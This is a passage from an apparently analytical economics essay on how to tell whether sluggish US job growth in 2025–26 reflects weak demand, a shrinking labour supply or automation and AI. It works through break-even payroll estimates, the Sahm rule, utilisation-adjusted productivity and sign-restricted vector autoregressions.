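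| Assumed trend growth in output per job | Expected jobs a month | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (implied by Kelly's figure) | 155,000 | 107,000 |
| 1.5% | 107,000 | 59,000 |
| 1.9% (actual growth) | 48,000 | none |

The middle row is close to the trend in Murray and Vidangos's data for 2025. Using that trend reduces Kelly's count of missing jobs by nearly half.

Even the full shortfall need not raise unemployment. If a labour force of 170 million starts with 4.3% unemployed and payrolls grow by 48,000 a month for a year, about 590,000 more people have work at the usual payroll ratio. The table shows what happens to unemployment if the labour force grows at the 2024 pace or at the pace Murray and Vidangos projected for 2026.

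| | Labour force grows 1.13% | Labour force grows 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in labour force | +1,920,000 | +70,000 |
| Change in employment | +590,000 | +590,000 |
| Change in unemployment | +1,330,000 | −520,000 |
| Unemployment rate after a year | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Kelly mainly blames a lack of available workers, and unemployment did fall over the year to November 2026. J.P. Morgan's *US economic outlook* had already forecast average gains of only 50,000 jobs a month in 2026, with unemployment peaking at 4.5%, partly because workers would be scarce. A forecast deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards, and this one was close on both jobs and unemployment.

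Scarce labour explains why unemployment didn't rise, but not how output kept growing at 2.3% with so few extra workers. If output per job had grown at 1.1%, output would have grown by only about 1.5%. Either the normal trend was higher than Kelly assumed, or something lifted productivity above it. Automation may be the cause, and the labour shortage could have encouraged it, since firms that can't find staff have more reason to buy machines and software.

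### Separating the three causes

Unemployment and output together give a rough way to tell the causes apart. The last column adds the prime-age employment rate, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job.

| Main cause of weak job growth | Output growth | Unemployment | Prime-age employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Below trend | Rises | Falls |
| Automation | At or above trend | Rises, unless displaced workers leave the labour force | Falls |
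| Scarce workers | Near a trend that has itself slowed | Flat or falling | Steady or rising |

The trend in the output column has to reflect the current labour force. The automation row assumes that displaced workers don't soon find other jobs. If they do, total employment may not fall, and these figures won't show the displacement.

de Soyres, Fleck and colleagues (2026), in *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility*, explain why job growth alone used to work better as a guide to the cycle. Trend labour force growth usually shifts gradually, so a sudden change in job growth generally came from demand. That no longer holds when immigration can change the trend within a year. Davidson describes a calculation by John O'Trakoun of the Richmond Fed, who applied pre-pandemic relationships to the hiring rates of late 2025 and early 2026. They implied unemployment of 6% to 10%, while the actual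 rate was below 4.5%.

### Workers who stop looking

The unemployment rate counts as unemployed only people who are looking for work or waiting to be recalled from a layoff. Someone who loses a job to automation or weak demand and stops looking leaves the labour force, which lowers measured labour supply. If enough people do this, either cause can produce the flat unemployment listed in the table as a sign of scarce workers.

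The figures for November 2026 show how easily this can happen. Goldman Sachs, quoted by Econbrowser, noted that unemployment fell 0.11 points to 4.03% as employment rose by 22,000 and the labour force shrank by 178,000. Almost all of the fall in unemployment therefore came from the smaller labour force. One month of household data is too noisy to conclude much from, but the headline rate would have been the same whether those people had retired, left the country or stopped looking for work.

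Break-even estimates can contain the same error. Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated that break-even growth was about zero at the end of 2025, but 30,000 jobs a month when they held participation constant, so falling participation accounted for the difference. They acknowledge that it is difficult to tell in real time how much of such a decline reflects economic conditions. If the decline came from displaced workers leaving the labor force, counting it as reduced supply leaves them out of the job shortfall the test is meant to detect.

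Ageing and other slow changes could explain part of the decline. The CBO's estimate of potential participation, which Murray and Vidangos use, was falling fast enough in 2025 to lower break-even growth by about 13,000 jobs a month. The rest of the decline is a little under 20,000 jobs a month, though that figure is rough because the two estimates use different methods. It is about as large as the AI loss in the detection example, so the adjustment for labour supply could hide a loss of that size.

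The San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Slowdown in Labor Supply and Demand* (2026) is less reassuring than Cheremukhin and colleagues about the same balance. It finds that job growth and labour force growth slowed together up to mid-2025, and that immigration explains only part of the slowdown in supply. Participation also fell among people born in the United States, particularly women aged 16 to 24 and people over 65. Retirement could explain the fall among older people, but not among young women. Because participation tends to weaken with the job market, the San Francisco Fed treats the decline as a possible sign of fragility.

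The prime-age employment rate is a useful check because it counts displaced workers as not employed whether or not they are looking for work. It also leaves out most students and retirees, so ageing affects it much less than it affects overall participation. Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey* reports a rate of 80.7% in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average. If hundreds of thousands of prime-age workers had given up looking each year and nothing had offset the loss, the rate should have started to fall.

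Employ America, a research and advocacy group, also uses employment rates to calculate break-even growth. It starts with actual payroll growth and subtracts the part due to changes in employment rates within each demographic group and to differences in what the two surveys count. The remainder, about 10,000 jobs a month in late 2025, is roughly the growth needed to keep those rates constant. A displaced worker who stops looking lowers their group's employment rate, so the method doesn't count them as a reduction in labor supply. The result is close to estimates based on immigration data, which makes it hard to attribute most of the fall in break-even growth to people giving up on finding work.

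Both checks could still miss small losses. The United States has about 130 million people aged 25 to 54. If AI removed 20,000 of them from work every month for a year, their employment rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, which sampling error in the household survey could hide. The prime-age rate also excludes 22-year-olds who never get a first job and 60-year-olds who retire early after losing one. Analysts looking for those effects need employment and participation rates for narrower age groups, which are noisier because the samples are smaller.

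### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

Changes in labour supply can also make an economy appear to be in recession when it isn't. The Sahm rule signals the start of a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The July 2024 jobs report triggered the rule.

Shortly before the report, Fortune (2024) quoted Sahm warning that unusual shifts in labour supply from the pandemic and immigration were probably making the rule overstate the weakness. When the rule triggered, she told Fortune (2024) that she was not concerned that the economy was already in recession. About 420,000 people had entered the labour force that July. New arrivals who are still looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job, and the rule does not distinguish them from people laid off in a slump.

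Output growth supported Sahm's view. According to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), GDP grew 2.4% during 2024 and 2.0% during 2025. The consultancy RSM estimated in *Why the labor market is stronger than the unemployment rate indicates* that unemployment in August 2024 would have been 4.0% instead of 4.2% without the increase in labour supply. That 0.2-point difference is large relative to the rule's half-point threshold, but it explains only about a quarter of the 0.8-point rise in unemployment from its 2023 low.

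Slower hiring explains some of the rest. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the economy needed about 183,000 new jobs a month in 2024 to keep unemployment steady and added 166,000, a shortfall that would raise unemployment by only about 0.1 points over the year. Unemployment actually rose 0.4 points. Revisions have since lowered the 2024 average to a little over 100,000 jobs a month, according to Employ America, a shortfall that would raise unemployment by up to 0.6 points. The Sahm rule wrongly signaled a recession, but it did pick up weak hiring that the first payroll figures mostly missed.

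The rule had given false alarms before. The Dallas Fed found that unemployment crossed the threshold in November 1959 and November 1976 without a recession, and nearly crossed it in October 1967 and July 2003. The 1967 near miss came just after the "mini-recession" of 1966–67, and the 2003 one came during a jobless recovery. A rule based only on unemployment can respond to any of these events, and also to displacement by automation, because each can leave more people looking for work.

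When the labour force stops growing, the greater danger is that the rule fails to trigger when it should. In a labour force of 170 million, half a percentage point of unemployment is 850,000 people. If that many people lost their jobs and half of them stopped looking for work, an unemployment rate of 4.3% would rise to only about 4.6%, too little to trigger the rule.

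## Whether a rise in productivity is a trend or a phase of the cycle

US output per hour grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), while payrolls grew by an average of only 63,000 a month. Automation could produce this combination, and its effects should last. An ordinary upturn can also produce it for several quarters, until firms start hiring again.

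One strong quarter is weak evidence of either a trend or a phase of the cycle. BLS had reported the same 4.9% productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025. Musalem (2026), the president of the St. Louis Fed, noted in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that growth slowed to 1.6% and 0.8% in the next two quarters. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and more than half of that growth came in the last three months.

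The quarterly figure was also revised sharply within weeks. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives BLS's first estimate of 3.6%, which BLS raised to 4.9% after BEA revised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Year-over-year productivity growth changed much less, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%, so it is the safer number to use. Manufacturing productivity rose only 0.3% in the first estimate, so the surge came almost entirely from other industries.

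### Why productivity rises in an upturn

Hiring and training cost money, so a firm whose orders fall usually keeps some workers it doesn't currently need. Economists call this labour hoarding. When orders return, the firm can give those workers more to do, and it may put off hiring until it is confident the orders will last. Productivity is therefore procyclical, meaning it tends to fall in slumps and jump in upturns even if technology stays the same.

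Suppose a factory with 100 workers normally makes 100 units a month:

| Stage | Units | Workers | Units per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Slump | 90 | 96 | 0.94 |
| Early upturn | 100 | 96 | 1.04 |
| Later upturn | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Between the slump and the early upturn, output rises 11% and the factory hires nobody. It now makes as much as before the slump with four fewer people, as it would if it had bought a machine to replace them. The difference appears only later, when a factory without a new machine has to hire four people because the remaining staff can't keep up the pace, and its productivity falls back.

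Measuring output per hour removes part of the problem, because overtime adds to hours as well as output. But BLS doesn't measure how hard people work within an hour, and running a machine for two shifts instead of one doesn't add to the measured stock of machines.

Delayed hiring fits some of what happened in 2025. Fleming, in *U.S. Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Third Quarter*, attributes that quarter's gain to strong output with little increase in hours, at a time of uncertainty over government policy. The economist Michael Gapen argued in Fortune (2026) that richer households were sustaining demand while companies hired less. Households earning over $150,000 bought 43% of new cars, up from 30% five years earlier. If firms put off hiring because they doubted this demand would last, some of the productivity gain should disappear once they hire.

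The weak point in this explanation is that the United States wasn't recovering from an official recession. 22V Research (2026) argues that many parts of the economy have gone through something like a recession and rebound since 2022, and that it is far too early to assume that faster productivity growth will last. That is plausible, but productivity has now grown quickly for more than three years, a long time for firms to rely on extra effort.

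### Splitting productivity growth into its parts

Economists can go further by growth accounting, which splits productivity growth into things they can measure and a remainder they can't:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth in labour quality + growth in total factor productivity

Capital here means equipment, buildings and software, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners, roughly a third in the United States. Labour quality covers the skills and experience of the workforce. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the remainder, which includes better technology and management as well as any measurement errors in the other terms.

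TFP also includes extra effort and longer machine hours, so it rises in an upturn like the factory's. A further step takes those out:

growth in adjusted TFP = growth in TFP − growth in utilisation

Utilisation is how intensively firms use the workers and machines they already have. The standard US estimates come from a quarterly series that Fernald (2012) described in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*. Nobody records effort, so the method infers it from hours per worker, which employers do report. A firm that suddenly needs more output tends to lengthen the working week, push its staff harder and run its machines for longer at the same time, so a change in hours is a guide to changes in effort and machine use.

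Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, applied this accounting to the period from early 2023 to mid-2026, when output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5% a year. The table compares Li's figures with those for 2005–22. Li doesn't state the contribution of labour quality, so the table's figure for it is productivity growth minus the other contributions.

| Percentage points a year | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
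|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour and utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 | about +0.6 |
| Labour quality (implied) | about 0.3 | 0.5 | about +0.2 |
| Adjusted TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

So 0.7 points of the 2.5% growth are unexplained, and only 0.2 points of that is new. By comparison, adjusted TFP grew 2% a year in 1996–2004, when computers and the internet spread through American business.

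The most recent year looks weaker still. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, which publishes Fernald's series, TFP grew 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but adjusted TFP fell 0.42%. Averaging its quarterly figures gives the rest:

| Four quarters to mid-2026 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Capital per hour and labour quality | 0.9 |
| Utilisation | 1.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | −0.4 |
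| Growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

Most of that year's gain therefore came from working existing staff and equipment harder, which can't go on indefinitely. These figures stop before the 4.9% quarter.

I would not take the fall in adjusted TFP literally.

Technology rarely gets worse, yet the quarterly estimates swung from annualised growth of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to a fall of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. The San Francisco Fed notes that the quarterly series omits some corrections, including those for imperfect competition and for work moving between industries. If firms that can't find staff permanently lengthen the working week, the method will treat the change as temporary.

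A small remainder doesn't rule out automation either, because a firm that replaces workers with machines or software raises its capital per hour. But capital per hour also rises when firms simply stop hiring. In the year to mid-2026, capital grew about 3.0% and hours about 0.4%, so capital per hour grew 2.6%. With α at a third, that added about 0.9 points to productivity growth. If hours had grown 1.4%, the same investment would have added only about 0.5 points. Measured labour quality also rises when firms hire fewer beginners, because the average worker becomes more experienced.

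A small rise in productivity growth could also account for the job losses at issue. The loss of 20,000 jobs a month in the earlier detection example adds up to 0.15% of payrolls in a year. If output stayed the same, AI would need to add only about 0.15 points to annual productivity growth to remove that many jobs. The 0.2-point rise in adjusted TFP would be enough, but the estimates are far too noisy to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

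### Whether AI explains the recent rise

The timing suggests that AI investment did not start the pickup in productivity growth. *Productivity and Employment*, published by Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz in Money and Banking in August 2026, finds that productivity growth picked up after 2023, but that the contribution to GDP growth from investment in computing equipment, software, and research and development jumped only after 2024. That contribution reached about one percentage point by early 2026, just short of its 1999 peak. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz conclude that the extra capital came too late to have caused the pickup.

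So far, they argue, AI looks like added demand, because companies are buying chips and building data centres, many of which don't yet produce anything. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, took the same view in November, saying that the build-out was already pushing up demand and inflation, while any help from productivity was still to come (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Added demand can itself raise measured productivity for a while if suppliers meet the new orders by working their existing staff harder. AI could then be responsible for part of the rise in utilisation without having automated anyone's job.

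But the timing argument covers only investment, and office workers can use chatbots even if their employers haven't invested in data centres. Money and Banking cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that people used AI in 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours in late 2024. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, which is a generous assumption, output per hour would be 0.3% to 1.4% higher in total, or roughly 0.2 to 0.7 points a year if the gain built up over two years. That would account for anywhere from very little to much of the one-point acceleration since 2023.

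Industry figures give only limited evidence that AI is driving the rise in productivity. Li found that professional services, one of the four industries that use AI most, increased its contribution to productivity growth more than any other industry. The other three, information, finance and education, contributed no more than before the pandemic. If AI were driving the national figure, one would expect a more consistent pattern across the four, although output is hard to measure in several of them.

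Capital Economics, a consultancy, gives AI more credit. After the strong third quarter of 2025, it argued that the AI boom was bringing the US economy lasting benefits well beyond the value of data-centre investment. Productivity had grown 1.9% over the year, up from about 1% a year in the decade before the pandemic and faster than in other rich countries. The two weak quarters that followed made that judgement look premature. Growth of 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 strengthens its case, although neither annual figure separates the effect of AI from other causes.

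Musalem has a broader explanation. He thinks companies invested in many kinds of automation after the pandemic because labour and other costs were rising fast, and that AI is a plausible contributor but probably not the only one. Automation could therefore have caused job losses even if AI did not. He also cites research by St. Louis Fed economists that found higher productivity in occupations where AI use had become more common. These gains may not fully show up in national productivity, because when one industry becomes more productive and its prices fall, workers and money often move to industries where productivity grows slowly.

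### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a powerful new technology might barely show in productivity figures at first, because firms have to retrain people, write software and reorganise work before it pays off. Statisticians miss much of this investment, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, in a J shape.

Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a year. It moves five of them off production to reorganise the business around AI, and output drops to 95. Measured productivity falls 5%, although the five are building something valuable. The next year everyone returns to production and each person makes 10% more than they did originally, so output reaches 110. Measured productivity rises 15.8% from the previous year, although the true improvement is 10%. The official figures understate productivity while the company invests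 and overstate its growth when the investment pays off.

The J-curve could help explain why adjusted TFP fell in the year to mid-2026. Data centres that aren't yet in full use would have a similar effect, because growth accounting counts them as capital before they produce much. Weak TFP therefore doesn't prove that AI is doing little. But the J-curve is hard to test with current data, because it predicts low productivity now and high productivity later, and productivity would also be low now if AI had little effect.

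It also explains weak hiring poorly. In the example, the company still needs all 100 people in the year measured productivity dips. Any job losses would come later, once the reorganisation is finished and the company can make 100 units with 91 people.

### Why the newest trend is the hardest to estimate

An economist can identify the productivity trend in 1996 using data from before and after that year, but the later data don't exist yet for 2026. Without them, the start of a lasting acceleration looks the same as one good year.

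Changes in the productivity trend are hard to recognise as they happen. New York Fed president Williams (2026) calls this the recognition problem in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. He notes that US productivity growth over a year has ranged from −2% to 7%, while the trend has ranged only from about 1.5% in slow periods to 3% in fast ones. In the 1970s, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend gradually for most of the decade and then sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown began. Professional forecasters were also years late in recognising the speed-up of the mid-1990s and the slowdown of the mid-2000s.

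Williams doesn't blame a lack of imagination. He gets similar delays from a Kalman filter, a standard method for separating a trend from noise. In simplified form, it works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (latest growth − old estimate)

K, the gain, sets how much each new figure changes the estimate. Suppose the true trend jumps from 1.5% to 3% and K is 0.15 a year (an invented value). If productivity then grows exactly 3% every year, the estimate is only 1.7% after one year, 2.1% after three and 2.3% after five. A larger K would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms. With K at 0.5, one unusual year of 4% growth would raise the estimate from 1.5% to 2.75%.

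Another approach assumes that the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth and calculates the probability of being in each. In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster estimate a 57% chance that the United States was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025, based on output per hour. The estimate falls to 21% when they use adjusted TFP. Musalem's staff, using a related method, estimated a 25% chance in early 2026.

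Abdelrahman and Foerster then reran their model with data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The results were similarly unclear, and more optimistic for output per hour than for TFP. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism about AI. The test shows that a real boom can start with mixed signals, but it covers only one boom. Weighing the resemblance also requires knowing how often the same signals were not followed by a boom. Economists in 1997 faced an even harder task than the exercise suggests, because the figures they had were later revised.

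### Errors in the output gap

The same problem affects the output gap, the difference between actual and potential output, which many economists use to judge how much of a jobs shortfall comes from weak demand. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared early estimates of the US gap with current estimates for the same quarters. Across 111 quarters between 1993 and early 2026, the average revision, up or down, was 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of those quarters, the early estimate put output on the opposite side of potential from the current estimate.

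Errors this large tend to run in one direction for years instead of cancelling out. From 2002 to 2014, every early estimate was too pessimistic, by an average of 1.5 points. That period includes much of the jobless recoveries after the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, so analysts at the time saw more slack than current estimates show and had too much reason to blame weak demand for missing jobs.

Current estimates can also be wrong, however. After a long slump, economists often lower their estimates of potential output because actual output has stayed low. Some of the apparent error in early estimates may instead be lasting damage from weak demand, which later estimates count as structural.

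The economist Athanasios Orphanides considered errors of this kind the main underlying cause of the high inflation of the 1970s. As Money and Banking describes his 1999 work, policymakers hadn't noticed that the growth of potential output had slowed. They saw slack that wasn't there and tried to remove it with easier policy, which led to inflation. Musalem also attributes the inflation partly to the Fed's habit of blaming oil prices and other causes outside its control.

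Orphanides proposed responding to inflation and to changes in economic activity, and relying less on the level of the output gap. An error that repeats from one year to the next cancels out when you calculate the change. If early estimates put the gap at −3.5% one year and −3.0% the next, and the true figures are −2.0% and −1.5%, both estimates are wrong by 1.5 points but the change of +0.5 points is right. Orphanides found that errors in early estimates of the change were about a tenth the size of errors in the level. An analyst of job losses can therefore use the change in the gap without knowing its size. If employment falls while the gap is closing, weak demand is a less likely cause.

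This works only if the analyst's estimate of potential output growth is about right. Suppose AI raises that growth rate from 2% to 3% and output grows 2.5%. An analyst who still assumes 2% will think demand is outpacing supply by half a point a year, when supply is in fact outpacing demand by half a point and slack is growing. The mistake repeats every year until the analyst recognises the new trend, and a central bank that shares it may raise interest rates when it should be cutting them. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also warn of the opposite mistake. If an investment boom lifts productivity for a few years and AI then disappoints, policymakers could overestimate potential output, as they did in the 1970s.

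## What prices, wages and the labour share add

Jobs can stall while output grows because workers are scarce or because software is replacing them. Output and employment alone can't identify which is the cause, but wages may help, since scarcity should raise pay and replacement should put downward pressure on it. Economists also look at prices and at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers.

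None of these series identifies a cause without further assumptions. Economists usually combine data with assumptions using a structural vector autoregression, a method central to a long debate about whether better technology reduces employment.

### How a structural vector autoregression works

The economist starts with a few series, such as quarterly growth in output and jobs, and uses past values of all of them to predict each one. With two series and one quarter of history, the equations are

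output growth = a₁ + b₁ × last quarter's output growth + c₁ × last quarter's job growth + output surprise

job growth = a₂ + b₂ × last quarter's output growth + c₂ × last quarter's job growth + jobs surprise

A surprise fall in jobs could come from weak demand, automation or anything else. The economist therefore assumes that the surprises are mixtures of separate, unrelated causes, called shocks:

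output surprise = p × demand shock + q × automation shock

jobs surprise = r × demand shock + s × automation shock

The four unknowns p, q, r and s can't be determined because the data provide only three numbers: how much the output surprises vary, how much the jobs surprises vary, and how closely the two move together.

Suppose the surprises in output and jobs each have a standard deviation of one percentage point and are uncorrelated. One shock could be moving only output and another only jobs. Alternatively, a typical demand shock could raise both by 0.71 points, while a typical automation shock raises output by 0.71 points and cuts jobs by 0.71 points. Both explanations imply the same standard deviations (0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1) and zero correlation, so in a standard model we could not tell which is right, even with more data on these two series.

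The missing information has to come from theory. A model with n series needs at least n(n − 1)/2 extra restrictions, which is one for two series and six for four. With these restrictions, the economist can calculate how each series responds to a shock over the following quarters, how much of its variation each shock explains, and which shocks moved the series in a particular year.

### Whether better technology reduces hours

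Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, assumed that only technology can change labour productivity permanently. A rush of orders can also raise productivity, but that effect should fade. This assumption is enough to separate the effects of technology from those of everything else using two series, productivity and hours worked.

Galí found that hours fell persistently after a technology improvement. Many economists at the time had expected them to rise, because more productive workers are worth employing for longer. Productivity and hours moved in opposite directions after technology shocks and in the same direction after other shocks. Most of the results held in the majority of the G7 countries.

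Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004) challenged Galí's assumption that only technology changes productivity permanently. They pointed out in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* that capital taxes or a permanent shift of work between industries could do so too. A lasting fall in immigration might have the same effect today if it changed the mix of jobs, and Galí's method would then attribute the change to technology.

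Basu and colleagues reached a similar result without that assumption. For each industry, they estimated technological change as the part of output growth not explained by inputs, economies of scale, or changes in effort and machine use. They then combined the estimates for 29 industries into an annual US series ending in 1996. Its correlation with growth in hours in the same year was −0.48. Technology and the use of inputs tended to move in opposite directions in 24 of the 29 industries.

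Basu and colleagues found that after a 1% improvement in technology, output changed little in the first year while hours fell sharply. Hours then recovered over the next two years, and output eventually rose by about 1.5%. Prices fell by about 0.5% at first and by about 1% in the end. Because money wages stayed flat, real wages rose, but they were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this because they doubted that recorded wages reflect what labour costs a firm from one year to the next.

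Slow-moving prices would explain the pattern. Suppose a firm with 100 workers becomes 1% more productive but doesn't change its prices. Its customers have no reason to buy more, so it needs only 99 workers. Once it cuts its prices, sales rise and it hires again. Basu and colleagues cite a study of Italian firms by Marchetti and Nucci, who found that better technology led firms to use fewer inputs only if they were slow to change their prices.

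This makes cyclical and structural job losses harder to tell apart. New technology starts the losses, but they reverse within about two years, and a central bank could prevent many of them by cutting interest rates quickly enough. Therefore, an analyst who shows that a productivity gain reduced employment still has to show that the jobs won't come back.

Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson replied to Galí in 2003. They accepted his assumption about productivity but modelled the level of hours per person instead of growth in hours. With that change, hours rose after a technology improvement.

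The choice between levels and growth rates matters because it depends on how hours per person behave in the long run. If they return to the same normal level, their current level is useful information that growth rates discard. If the normal level drifts, using the level can create a false relation with anything else that drifts. US productivity grew faster before 1973 than after it, and hours per person in private business were also higher on average before 1973, partly because farms employed far more people in the 1950s. In a model that uses levels, that coincidence can produce a false estimate of technology's effect on hours. Fernald, in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, found that once the model allows for breaks in the productivity trend, hours fall sharply after technology improves, whether the model uses their level or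 growth rate.

The critics also suggested that past hours could predict Basu and colleagues' technology series, a sign that the series might still contain traces of the business cycle. The evidence for this was weak. If there were no real relation, a link at least as strong as the one in the data would appear by chance 11% of the time, and 39% of the time once Basu and colleagues removed the 1973 break. They also ran a test like Galí's on their series. Hours fell in both versions of the test, although the fall was significant only at about the 10% level in the version using growth rates.

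In the decades before 2000, improvements in technology probably reduced hours worked for a year or so. The method has the same difficulty with trends when applied to the 2020s. Productivity growth and workforce growth both changed within a few years of 2022, so a model with fixed trends could attribute one change to the other.

### How economists isolate automation

Galí's technology shock covers every lasting productivity gain, including gains that make employers want more workers. To isolate automation, economists can use sign restrictions, which specify only the direction in which each shock moves each series. They generate many candidate solutions that fit the data equally well and keep those with the specified signs.

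In the two-series example, suppose demand shocks must move output and jobs in the same direction, and automation must move them in opposite directions. The solution with 0.71 everywhere meets both conditions. So does one in which automation raises output by 0.17 points and cuts jobs by 0.98, which accounts for 97% of the variation in jobs. Swapping the 0.17 and the 0.98 also gives a valid solution, but automation's share falls to 3%. If the computer draws candidates evenly across the whole range, the median estimate will be 50%, entirely because of how it draws them.

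Sign restrictions narrow the set of possible answers without selecting one, and within that set the data don't change the weights the economist started with. Lanne, Luoto and Rybarczyk (2026) describe this as a well-known limit of the method in *Inference in Tightly Identified and Large-Scale Sign-Restricted SVARs*. Adding series and restrictions makes the set smaller.

Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli (2020), in *The Decline of the Labor Share*, used four US series from 1983 to 2018: GDP per person, real hourly wages, hours per person and real corporate profits per person. They derived the signs by simulating an economic model 10,000 times with different parameter values and looking for directions that almost always held. The restrictions apply 16 quarters after a shock:

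| | Workers lose bargaining power | Automation | Firms lose pricing power | Better investment technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | + | + | + | + |
| Real wages | − | − | + | + |
| Hours | + | − | unrestricted | unrestricted |
| Profits | unrestricted | unrestricted | − | + |

A shock in the opposite direction, such as firms gaining pricing power, reverses every sign in its column. Automation is the only one of the four shocks that raises GDP while lowering both wages and hours.

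Bergholt and colleagues placed no restriction on the labour share itself. They calculated it from the other responses:

% change in labour share = % change in real wages + % change in hours − % change in output

Suppose automation raises output by 0.2% and lowers wages by 0.3% and hours by 0.4% (invented figures). The labour share then falls by 0.9%, from 60% of income to about 59.5%. The signs assumed in the table guarantee a fall at 16 quarters, so the data can only help estimate the size of that fall and the share's path in other quarters.

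Bergholt and colleagues attributed at least half of the variation in the labour share to automation, and over 80% in the short run. They found that automation had pulled the share down increasingly since the early 2000s, and that firms' growing market power had added to the decline, especially after 2009.

But automation explained little of the variation in GDP or hours. The labour share can fall a long way because income moves from workers to owners, without a comparable fall in employment, so it is a poor measure of how many jobs automation has removed.

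Bergholt and colleagues warn that the label is only reliable if the theory behind it is right, because the method treats any other force with the same signs as if it were automation. Moving production abroad could be one such force. They thought the growth of very large, capital-intensive "superstar" firms would probably raise output and wages while reducing hours, but if it lowered wages instead, the method could not distinguish it from automation.

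The table has no column for an ordinary slump because the study concerns lasting changes. The four shocks must account for all the variation in the data, so the method would attribute any effect of weak demand that remained after 16 quarters to one of them. This makes the method better suited to explaining a decline over 20 years than to deciding whether one weak year of hiring was cyclical.

### Why AI may not follow the automation pattern

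Bergholt and colleagues based their description of automation partly on research into industrial robots, and AI could have different effects. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), notes that AI's effect on employment depends on how much work it automates, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and whether new kinds of work appear.

The effect on wages is also uncertain. If AI takes over the simpler parts of a specialist's job and demand for the specialist's remaining work grows, pay can rise. If AI lets people with less training do expert work, pay in the occupation can fall while employment grows. The sign restrictions would misclassify this second case as a loss of worker bargaining power, because the pattern for both is higher output, lower wages and more hours worked. In the first case, if firms also needed fewer specialists, the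 combination of higher output, higher wages and fewer hours would match the pattern for superstar firms.

These are effects within occupations, and the national totals could differ. Most of the research that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed assesses which tasks AI could take over. It gives little guidance on how wages and employment would respond across a whole economy.

Average wages can also rise when the mix of workers changes, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a company employs 90 experienced people at $40 an hour and 10 beginners at $20, for an average of $38. If AI leads it to drop five of the beginners, the average rises 2.5%, to about $38.95. An economist who expected automation to lower wages would see the opposite in the average. This matters for AI because beginners may be among the first to lose work. Wage measures that hold the mix of jobs fixed reduce the problem.

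### What to expect under four causes

The next table gives the direction of each series over the first year or two, compared with what would otherwise have happened. A question mark after a direction means the opposite is also possible in theory. A question mark alone means theory gives no clear expectation.

| | Weak demand | Automation | Fewer workers | AI investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
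| Output | Down | Up? | Down | Up |
| Jobs | Down | Down? | Down | Up |
| Unemployment | Up | Up? | Down? | Down |
| Inflation | Down | Down? | ? | Up |
| Real wages | ? | Down? | Up? | ? |
| Labour share | ? | Down | ? | ? |

Inflation is of limited help in distinguishing weak demand from automation. Weak demand lowers it because firms struggle to sell, and automation tends to lower it by cutting costs. Both also tend to raise unemployment, so low inflation with rising unemployment fits either. The main difference between them is in output, but using output brings back the problem of not knowing the current trend.

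Wages are more useful for distinguishing automation from a shortage of workers. In the model Bergholt and colleagues used, the bargaining-power shock also covers demographic and other changes in labour supply. A shrinking supply of workers is that shock in reverse, so output and hours fall while real wages rise, whereas automation tends to lower wages.

The inflation cell for fewer workers is uncertain because people who leave the country also stop buying things there. Employers may have to pay more, which would push prices up, but shops have fewer customers, which would push prices down. The effect on the labour share depends on how easily firms can replace people with machines. If that is difficult, a shortage of workers raises pay enough to increase the labour share. Bergholt and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in the United States.

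Weak demand can move the labour share in both directions. In the earlier factory example, output fell to 90 units while the factory kept 96 of its 100 workers. If pay and prices stay the same, a labour share that is normally 60% rises to 64% in the slump. It drops to 57.6% when output returns to 100 units with 96 workers, and returns to 60% only after the factory rehires. An analyst who looked only at the early upturn would see rising output, no hiring and a falling labour share, even though the factory had not automated any work.

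The labour share has this weakness because it is closely tied to productivity. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

growth in labour share = growth in real wages − growth in output per hour

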